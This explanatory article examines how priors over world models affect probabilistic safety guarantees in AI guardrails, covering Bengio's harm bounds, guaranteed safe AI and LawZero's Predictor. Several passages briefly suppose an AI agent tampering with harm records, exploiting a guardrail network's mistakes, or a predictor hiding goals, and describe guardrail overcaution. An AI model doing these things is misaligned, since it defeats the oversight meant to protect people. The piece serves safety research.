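# Expert-elicited priors over world models in probabilistic AI safety guarantees

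## Probabilistic safety guarantees and where a prior comes in

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a calculated upper limit on how likely an AI system is to cause harm. In several proposals for safe AI, a separate program calculates this limit for each action the system is about to take and blocks the action if the limit is too high. The calculation needs a description of how the relevant part of the world works. Usually several rival descriptions fit the known facts, so the calculation also needs a starting weight for each one. Statisticians call this set of weights a prior. One way to get a prior is expert elicitation, in which people who know the subject state the weights under a fixed procedure. It is an open question whether these weights are good enough to support a safety guarantee.

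The proposals respond to a weakness of testing. A test can show that an AI system is capable of dangerous behaviour, but failing to provoke such behaviour is little evidence of safety, since the next user may try something else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper favours holding AI to the safety standard applied to bridges. It notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of what they were building.

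*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the idea in which the check happens while the system is running, because nobody can test every possible pair of query and answer in advance. The guardrail estimates the risk of each candidate action in its context and rejects the action if the risk is above a threshold.

### One water main, three models

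A small example with invented numbers shows what the prior does. Suppose an AI system runs the pumps of a town's water network and proposes to raise the pressure in an old main for one night. Harm, here, means that the main bursts. The engineers have three world models, that is, three mathematical descriptions that give probabilities for what will happen after an action. (Bengio and colleagues call a world model a "theory".)

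- On the sound model, the pipe is in good order and the chance of a burst tonight is 0.1%.
- On the corroded model, the wall has thinned along its whole length. The pipe tends to leak even at ordinary pressure, and the chance of a burst is 2%.
- On the weak-joint model, the pipe is fine except for one bad joint, which holds at ordinary pressure and often gives way above it. The chance of a burst is 40%.

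The data are a month of records at ordinary pressure, with no leaks. Each model gives some probability to a month like that, and this probability is the model's likelihood: say 0.8 for the sound model, 0.2 for the corroded one and 0.8 for the weak joint. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior. It multiplies each model's prior weight by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the new weights add up to one:

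P(i | D) = P(i) × P(D | i) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(D | j)

P(i) is the prior weight of model i, D stands for the data and P(D | i) is the likelihood. The result, P(i | D), is the posterior, the weight on the same model after taking the data into account. The probability of harm is then the average of what the three models predict, weighted by the posterior:

P(harm | D) = Σᵢ P(i | D) × P(harm | i)

Two people might supply different priors. The operator, who has run this main for years without trouble, gives the weak joint a weight of 0.01. An inspector who has dug up similar pipes gives it 0.20.

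| Model | Chance of a burst | Likelihood | Operator's prior | Operator's posterior | Inspector's prior | Inspector's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.645 |
| Corroded | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.097 |
| Weak joint | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.258 |
| Probability of harm | | | | 0.8% | | 10.6% |

If the guardrail's threshold is 1%, it allows the action under the operator's prior and blocks it under the inspector's. Only the prior differs between the two cases, which use the same models, records and rule.

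More data will not settle the matter if the pressure stays ordinary, because the sound pipe and the weak joint then predict the same observations. Data often do settle such questions, since the posterior converges on the true model when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the prior gave that model some weight, and no two models predict the same observations. Here, a thousand further months without a leak would eliminate the corroded model but leave the ratio between the other two where the prior put it, at 70 to 1 for the operator and 5 to 2 for the inspector. Their harm probabilities would end up near 0.7% and 11.5%, respectively.

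Only a night at high pressure could show which of the two models is right, and the guardrail exists to prevent that experiment. Bengio and colleagues likewise want guarantees that do not depend on potentially harmful exploration. If the weak joint is real, the true risk is 40%, and even the inspector's average is well below that. This is why Bengio and colleagues bound the risk with a cautious but still plausible model rather than the average, though their bounds also require the prior to give the true model some weight.

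### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and gave it three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the AI system, or a single output of it, against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee.

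One of their examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier must establish that the risk from a given sequence is below a conservative limit.

The strongest form of guarantee is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. A sound upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct only as computing time grows is weaker still. All of these guarantees hold relative to the world model. A flawless proof that the sequence is harmless in the model gives little assurance if the model has the biology wrong, so the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

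How far anyone can trust a world model depends on where it came from. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possibilities into six levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
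- Level 3: the world model is one probabilistic causal model or a distribution over several, perhaps generated with machine learning, and human domain experts have audited it fully.
- Level 4: formal proofs show that the world model is a sound simplification of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Engineers can write an adequate model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems. In those settings, a machine has to learn the model. Many learning methods tend to produce confident but wrong predictions in new situations. As in the water-main example, the remedy in principle is to infer a distribution over many models instead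 of settling on one. Computing that distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so a neural network has to approximate it. A model learned this way reaches Level 2, or higher if it passes further checks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and adds that they "remain challenging to construct".

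An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough for such guarantees. One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues give is that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, but the beliefs could still be false. Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but such a model might exist only in a form that nobody can read, and they concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

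Their remaining reply is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The bound accounts for possible error in the model, but somebody has to choose ε, which takes the same kind of judgment as the inspector used in assigning a weight to the weak joint.

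### Supplying a prior and checking one

Levels 2 and 3 are where expert judgment about weights enters the framework, and it enters in two different ways.

At Level 2 the machine proposes the weights and people check them. Checking is less work than assigning weights. If a network trained on pipe records gave the weak joint a weight of one in a million, the inspector could object without having worked out weights for every other model. But the test covers only models that a person has already written down, and Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how much credence is enough. A low weight is also hard to interpret when it comes from a network that has already learned from data, because the prior may have been too low, the data may count against the model, or the network may have approximated the posterior badly.

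A full audit, as at Level 3, requires more from the experts. Experts who approve a whole distribution over models must justify its weights and replace any that look wrong. In the extreme case, they supply the prior themselves, as the operator and the inspector did.

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines elicitation as a structured process that draws out domain experts' knowledge and expresses it as prior probability distributions. Commonly, an analyst questions an expert and turns the answers into probabilities.

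Experts are not the only source of a prior. Medical statisticians often base theirs on earlier data. Elicitation is especially useful when the available data cannot verify the quantity in question, as with the weak joint. But Mikkola and colleagues report that people who build Bayesian models do not routinely use elicitation, which they attribute to methods that do not work for arbitrary models, tools that fit badly with modelling software, and a shortage of convincing successes. Their review deals with priors for the parameters inside a model, such as the pressure at which a joint fails. A guardrail needs weights on whole models, and it isn't obvious that methods made for parameters will work for that.

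### ARIA's programme and its change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this framework since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, was the lead author of the framework paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Human teams would audit the mathematical models, because the certification would depend entirely on them. A machine-learning arm with £18 million would build the world models, aiming at Levels 2 to 4.

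That arm no longer exists. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably emerge without it. He thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director, as ARIA (2026) announced in April.

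The current plan dates from May 2026, when Ammann restated the programme's thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million has gone to open-source languages and software that AI agents can use to produce computer-checkable models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists £59 million in backing for the programme and invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

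The new plan still includes elicitation and auditing. As machines take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small trusted program can check a proof but not whether its premises are true. The tooling work therefore includes interfaces for eliciting goals, specifications, assumptions and requirements, even where the knowledge is tacit or spread over several parties, and for auditing the results by exposing hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A prior over world models is one such assumption, although Ammann does not single it out.

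The turn to cybersecurity moves the programme's near-term work away from the cases where a prior matters most. When Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guaranteed safe system for translating code, its world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. These are premises to accept or reject, so nobody has to weigh rival theories. That would be necessary for the scientific models that Ammann names as a further frontier, such as those of epidemics, the climate and the economy, where the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

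## How Bayesian harm bounds use the prior

The water-main guardrail averaged the forecasts of its three models, and the average stayed well below 40% even if the weak joint was real. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this problem with a committee of wise humans. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states how likely it is to cause harm. Averaging their answers gives each member an equal vote, which works if most members agree with the one who is right but understates the risk if that member is in a minority warning of harm.

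A guardrail can use the highest probability of harm given by any candidate theory. The true probability cannot be higher, because the correct theory is one of the candidates. But a single theory that gives a high probability of harm for nearly every action would make the guardrail block nearly everything. Theories also differ in credibility, so a high estimate should count only if the theory behind it has a high enough posterior probability, which depends on the prior. The harm bounds that Bengio and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025 are, in effect, rules for deciding which theories with high harm estimates a guardrail can ignore.

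### The bound for independent data

The simpler result (Proposition 3.3) applies when the posterior converges on the true model, which requires independent data, models that all predict differently and some prior weight on the truth. From some point on, no other model then has a higher posterior. The guardrail looks for a cautious but plausible model c, the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm:

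c = the model i that maximises P(i | D) × P(harm | i)

Once the true model i* has the highest posterior, the true probability of harm is at most the probability that c predicts. The proof takes one line:

P(i* | D) × P(harm | c) ≥ P(c | D) × P(harm | c) ≥ P(i* | D) × P(harm | i*)

The left-hand inequality holds because no model has a higher posterior than i*, and the right-hand one because c maximises the product. Dividing both ends by P(i* | D) gives the bound.

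With the operator's numbers, the products are 0.0009 for the sound pipe, 0.0019 for the corroded one and 0.0051 for the weak joint. The weak joint has the largest product, so it is the cautious model. It gives a 40% chance of a burst, so the guardrail blocks an action that passed under the average of 0.8%.

That answer is right if the joint is weak, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The bound holds only after enough data, and nobody can tell how much is enough without knowing which model is true. The prior affects the amount needed. The logarithm of the ratio of the true model's posterior to a rival's starts at the logarithm of their prior ratio and rises with each observation, on average, by an amount that depends on how much the two models' predictions differ. The sound-pipe and weak-joint models predict the same records at ordinary pressure, so this amount is zero and no number of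 such records is enough. If the operator had given the weak joint a prior weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the rule would have picked the corroded model and put the risk at 2%.

### A floor under the true model's posterior

The data that an AI agent collects are not independent draws, because what it learns affects its actions and its actions affect what it observes. To cover this case, Bengio and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and allow several models to make the same predictions. They can then no longer show that the posterior converges on the true model, but they can show that the true model's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far.

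The argument follows the inverse of the true model's posterior, W = 1 / P(i* | D), which is large when the posterior is small. Suppose the next observation is z. Let p(z) be the probability that the true model gave it, and m(z) the average probability that all the models gave it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's posterior by p(z) / m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z) / p(z). Since the true model generates the data, z turns up with probability p(z), and the expected new value of W is

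Σ p(z) × W × m(z) / p(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model. The p(z) cancels, and the probabilities m(z) add up to at most one. So W never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

For example, suppose there are two models with posteriors of 0.5 each, so W is 2. The true model gives observation A a probability of 0.8 and observation B a probability of 0.2, while the other model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. After A, the true model's posterior rises to 2/3 and W falls to 1.5. After B, the posterior falls to 1/4 and W rises to 4. B is misleading and raises W by more than A lowers it, but B is also less likely, so the average W is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before the observation.

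An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 completes the argument. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If the chance of a tenfold rise were better than one in ten, a buyer could wait for it and make a profit on average. W starts at 1 / P(i*), and setting k = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2:

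with probability at least 1 − δ, P(i* | D) ≥ δ × P(i*) at all times

If the prior gives the true model a weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then with 95% probability that model's posterior probability never drops below 0.0005, however long the system runs. This lower bound is proportional to the prior weight and holds regardless of how quickly the data distinguish the models.

No general argument could give a much higher floor. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two models whose predictions differ only for the first observation, which is a 0 or a 1. The true model assigns probability δ to a 1, and its rival assigns it probability 1. Both models predict fair coin tosses after that, so later data cannot change the posterior. With the same prior weight of 0.01 and δ of 0.05, there is a 0.05 probability that the first observation is a 1 and the true model's posterior drops permanently to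 0.000505.

### From the floor to a limit on harm

The first harm bound follows directly (Proposition 4.3). The true probability of harm equals the true model's product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by its posterior. Replacing the posterior in the denominator with its floor can only make the result larger, and so can replacing the true model's product with the largest product of any model. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, at all times and for every action,

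P(harm | i*) ≤ maxᵢ [P(i | D) × P(harm | i)] / (δ × P(i*))

Bengio and colleagues call this bound weak, and with the operator's numbers it can be uninformative. The largest product is 0.0051. If the weak joint is the true model, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the upper bound on the probability of a burst is about 10, which no probability can exceed anyway. With that denominator, the bound would be 1% or lower only if no model's product exceeded 0.000005.

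The stronger bound (Proposition 4.5) avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the models by posterior and goes down the list. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that model and all those above it. Once one model fails this test, so do all the models below it. The models it keeps form the plausible set. If α is smaller than δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

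P(harm | i*) ≤ the highest P(harm | i) of any model in the plausible set

The condition on α ensures that the true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the true model's posterior never falls below δ × P(i*), which is greater than α. The combined posterior in the test cannot exceed one, so the threshold is never higher than α and the true model passes. A fixed cut-off at α would also keep the true model, but the relative test needs only the ratios between posteriors, which avoids computing the total in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

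α depends on P(i*), but nobody knows which model is i*. If the list of models is short, the smallest weight on it can be used in place of P(i*). The operator's smallest weight is 0.01, so any α below 0.0005 is small enough for δ = 0.05, whichever of the three models is true. All three models are then in the plausible set, and the guardrail blocks the action under the operator's prior as well as the inspector's. On a long list, the smallest weight may be tiny, and on an infinite list, there is no smallest weight. Somebody then has to estimate how much weight the prior gives to the true model without knowing which one it is, and if the estimate is too high, the guarantee is weaker than claimed.

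The disagreement returns with a larger α. At α = 0.1, only the sound model passes the test under the operator's prior, so the guardrail allows the action. Under the inspector's prior, the weak-joint model also passes, so the guardrail blocks the action.

### The size of the plausible set

A smaller α means more models to consult. Each model in the plausible set contributes at least a fraction α of the running total of posteriors, so each one after the first multiplies the total by at least 1 / (1 − α). The total starts at the top model's posterior and can never exceed one. If N is the number of models in the set, then

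(1 / (1 − α))ᴺ⁻¹ × (top posterior) ≤ 1

With α = 0.0001 and a top posterior of 0.5, N is at most 1 + ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900. If the data raise the top posterior to 0.99, the limit drops to about 100.

Computing forecasts from 6,900 models before every action might be feasible, but finding those models is harder. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest training a neural network to propose cautious but plausible models. However, the network will make mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit them.

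The set may also never shrink enough to permit a safe action. If the pipe is sound, the weak-joint theory stays in the set forever, because records at ordinary pressure never count against it, and the town never gets its extra pressure. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, noting that even unlimited data may leave some simple theories that predict harm from a harmless action. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour to the agent.

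Keeping such a model in the set is useful in another of the paper's cases, where one model predicts when harm occurs and a second predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will start to favour the second model, which is wrong. But if α is small enough, both models are very likely to be in the set until the first tampering. If the true model counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

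### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms that give random rewards. Each of the ten arms has a ten-bit string that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both its string and a hidden ten-bit string have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. Each possible hidden string is a world model, and the agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 models.

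Harm, here, is a reward above a certain threshold, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The threshold is roughly the average reward that the best arm can be expected to pay, so the arms most worth pulling are also the most dangerous. The setup imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which reject an arm if its estimated probability of explosion is above a limit C:

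- The first uses the cautious model from the bound for independent data, although its assumptions do not hold here.
- The second uses the most pessimistic model in the plausible set.
- The third uses the posterior average, as the water-main guardrail did.
- The fourth cheats by using the true model.

With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when C was small. At C = 0.1 it died often, because a 10% risk taken 25 times kills with a probability of about 93%. So even perfect knowledge of each action's risk does not make a long series of actions safe. With the posterior average, the agent also avoided death at small C but died often at larger C, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

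The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the set contained few models besides the top one, and the guardrail seldom rejected an arm. Deaths were frequent, and reward was higher up to a point, but reward began to fall at C = 0.1 because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes a little better or worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α.

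The theorem gives no guarantee in the middle range of α, which is the range of practical interest. For a given α, it guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α / P(i*). Since P(i*) is 1/1,024 here, the guarantee is about 90% at α = 0.0001 and disappears once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate run without rejections or deaths, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires at larger values of α, mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

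In the experiment, Bengio and colleagues drew the hidden string uniformly from the same 1,024 strings to which the agent gave equal weight, so the agent's prior was exactly right. The problem was also small enough to compute every posterior exactly. The results show how the choice of α affects the tradeoff between reward and deaths with a correct prior, but the experiment does not test a wrong one.

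Bengio's results in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume "a sufficiently broad prior". However, a broad prior can give the true model very little weight. If the prior is spread evenly over a million models, the true one gets a weight of one in a million, and α must be below 0.00000005 for 95% confidence. With a top posterior of 0.5, the limit on the size of the plausible set is then about 14 million, which is more than the total number of models. A useful prior has to include the true model and give it substantial weight.

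### A prior that favours short theories

The harm bounds take the prior as given, but the larger project behind them offers an account of where it might come from. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates causal theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. A main use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems, estimating risk across the plausible readings of a safety rule.

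The prior in this proposal comes from a formula that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down in some chosen language, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. Bengio and colleagues also see a safety benefit in it, because a theory containing a hidden agent with an agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda and so starts with a lower weight than a theory without one.

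Formulas like this remove the need to ask anyone for a weight, but they still require judgment. A theory can be short in one language and long in another, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open. A theory's length also doesn't indicate how much danger it implies. Suppose the main has 1,024 joints. A theory that one particular joint is weak needs ten more bits than the theory that the pipe is sound, because it has to identify the joint, so it gets 1/1,024 of the sound theory's weight. Even the operator, the less worried of the two, had put the ratio at 1 to 70.

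The weights also shrink quickly as theories get longer. If the shortest correct theory takes only 100 bits, its prior weight is about one in 10³⁰. For 95% confidence, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the limit on the size of the plausible set rises from a few thousand models to more than 10³¹. The theorems require the prior to give every theory some weight, and it does, but that alone does not make the bound usable.

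A neural network searching the space of theories can miss good ones entirely, so in their 2025 proposal Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses, to ensure that it considers them. The weights of these theories still come from the formula, the data and the available computing power. Computing power matters because the system tends to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation. For large molecules, for instance, it would come to give more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics. That makes sense for prediction, but it means that the weights in use can differ from those that the formula and the data imply.

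### LawZero's safety argument

LawZero, a nonprofit of which Bengio is co-president and scientific director, is trying to build the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of its central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Training pushes the Predictor's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, given a fixed prior and fixed data, and never rewards it for its answers' effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

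The main theorem concerns what could go wrong during training. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm above an agreed limit. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step,

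probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. The dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands is too.

The theorem is therefore useful only if R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer plausibility arguments that they are. They argue that R should be small because severe harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of them. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real errors may not be independent, and the theorem does not assume that they are. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Neither R nor C can be computed directly. A search for dangerous predictors could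 refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

The prior matters because the argument counts a predictor as dangerous if it raises the odds of harm *according to the posterior*. Bengio and colleagues say that the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the world, and that the posterior can be mistaken because of "misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". Suppose a bad prior leads to a posterior probability of one in a million that the joint is weak. A predictor that faithfully reports a negligible risk is honest in their sense, and it can count as safe even if the main then bursts.

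The harm bounds limit the true probability of harm, provided that the prior gives enough weight to the true model. The 2026 theorem does not need this condition, but it limits a different quantity, the chance that training will produce a predictor that departs dangerously from the posterior. The guardrail also differs, because it relies on the Predictor's own estimate, which approximates an average over models, rather than looking for the most pessimistic plausible model. A model that predicts harm can therefore be outvoted, like the committee member, although Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds.

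They also give a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe if a guardrail based on the posterior would be safe. Somebody has to check that assumption for each use, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

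LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, acknowledges most of these limits. It states that the argument rests on assumptions and addresses one risk, that of a predictor with hidden goals. But it also quotes Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calling the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". For that use, a prediction error caused by a bad prior could matter as much as a hidden goal.

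### Who sets the prior in LawZero's design

In effect, the designers choose the prior. Bengio and colleagues require it to give positive weight to every causal model that can be written in natural language, mathematics or code. They want it to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and suggest favouring short descriptions, as they did in 2025. They support the assumption that a correct model is among these by pointing to how much these languages can express. They do not ask experts to supply or approve the weights.

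The argument relies heavily on neutrality. One of its conditions is that training must not favour some futures over others, and the definition of this condition depends on the prior. Roughly, if one can relabel future events without changing the past or any prior probability, the relabelling must make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the published forecast influencing the direction. If the prior treats up and down alike, a predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 just as strongly, though it could still steer it towards zero. A lopsided prior removes the symmetry and, with it, this protection. Bengio and colleagues write that the condition provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

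Somebody could also rig the prior so that an honest predictor would steer events towards harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this case out of their argument and assume that both the prior and the data are neutral. An outside check on the prior might cover it.

Expert opinion reaches the Predictor as data. The system records most human statements as acts of communication, with their source and date, and treats their truth as a separate question. If an inspector says that a type of joint often fails, the system learns that the inspector said so, and must then estimate how likely an inspector would be to say this if it were false. This is a sensible way to treat testimony, and it lets the system learn which sources are reliable. But how far the warning moves the posterior depends on the system's prior over theories of why inspectors say what they say.

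## When the prior puts the wrong weight on the true model

Whoever chooses α has to estimate P(i*), the prior weight on the true model, and the estimate may be too high. An engineer might assume that the true model is one of the main candidates, each with a weight of at least 0.01, when it is a minor variant with a weight of 0.001.

The theorem that Bengio and colleagues prove for the plausible set applies for every δ above α / P(i*). It follows that

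probability that the true model ever drops out of the set ≤ α / P(i*)

The harm bound can fail only if the true model drops out, so its chance of failing has the same limit. A tenfold overestimate of P(i*) makes the guarantee ten times weaker than the engineer believes. With α = 0.0001, the limits are:

| Prior mass on the truth | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
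| 0.0001 | 100%, so no guarantee |
| 0.00001 | 1,000%, so no guarantee |

The guardrail runs the same calculation in every row, and nothing in its output shows which row applies.

The actual failure rate can be far below the limit, as it often was in the exploding bandit, but it can also come close. Suppose again that two models differ only about the first observation, and that the true model assigns a probability of 9.9% to a result to which the other assigns 100%. If that result occurs and the true model had a prior weight of 0.01, its posterior falls to about 0.001 and it stays in the set. If its prior weight was 0.001, its posterior falls to 0.000099 and it drops out permanently. Making the prior weight ten times smaller therefore raises the chance of losing the true model from zero to 9.9%.

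Mistakes of this size are easy to make with a prior that halves for every bit of description length. For a 100-bit model and δ = 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Whoever sets α has to guess the length of a correct model that hasn't been identified yet. If that model needs 107 bits instead of 100, its weight is 128 times smaller and the 1% limit rises above 100%. Seven bits is about one typed character, and changing the language used to write the models could easily add more.

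### How quickly data correct the prior

With independent data, the average amount by which each observation raises the logarithm of the true model's odds against a rival is the relative entropy,

Σ p(z) × ln[p(z) / q(z)]

where p(z) is the probability that the true model gives to observation z, and q(z) is the rival's. The unit is the nat. For instance, if a pressure alarm goes off on 50% of days according to the true model and on 43% according to the rival, the relative entropy is about 0.01 nats per day.

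Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the truth. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so it takes about 690 days, on average, to bring the odds to even, and another 460 to reach 100 to 1 in favour of the truth. After 690 days, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 3.7, so it would not be unusual for chance to leave the odds at 40 to 1 in either direction.

Correcting a tenfold error in the prior odds takes only 230 extra observations here. This is how data "wash out" a prior, and why statisticians with plenty of data often worry little about its exact weights. But the true model has to overtake every rival before the decision is made, and overtaking the rival whose predictions are closest to the truth takes the most observations.

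### Acting before the data have corrected the prior

In medicine, the observations needed to correct a wrong prior may not arrive in time. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) describes a doctor adjusting a patient's dose of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil. The doctor tries one of eight possible doses in each treatment cycle. The prior puts 80% on a dose that is wrong for this patient and divides the rest equally among the other seven, so the wrong dose starts with 28 times the weight of the right one.

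Their theorem gives a minimum loss for overturning such a prior in a hard case, for any method that prefers the doses it considers more probable. To identify the right dose with 99% confidence, the method must lose as much as it would in 30 cycles at a dose whose success rate is 20 percentage points too low, while the course of treatment in their example has only 12 cycles. The 99% confidence requirement accounts for about 20 of the 30 cycles, and the prior accounts for the other 10. Prior odds ten times worse would add another seven cycles.

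Much of the research on wrong priors concerns Thompson sampling, a method that draws one model at random from the posterior at each step and takes the best action under that model. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied it with two actions and two models. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the better action. When the prior mass on the truth, p, is small, the worst-case regret over T steps grows in proportion to √(T/p), so cutting p by a factor of 100 multiplies the worst-case regret by ten. They prove this by tracking the inverse of the true model's posterior, which Bengio and colleagues also use.

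Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask a different question. They assume that nature draws the true model from a correct prior while the learner uses a wrong one, and they compare the learner's expected reward with what it would have earned using the correct prior. They measure the error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of models. For Thompson sampling over H steps,

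expected loss ≤ 2 × H² × TV × B

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. With B = 1 and a TV of 0.01, the loss over 10 steps is at most 2, out of a possible 10. Over 50 steps the bound is 50, which is everything there was to lose. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with the square of H. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) warns against reading too much into this, because the hardest cases can put less and less prior mass on the truth.

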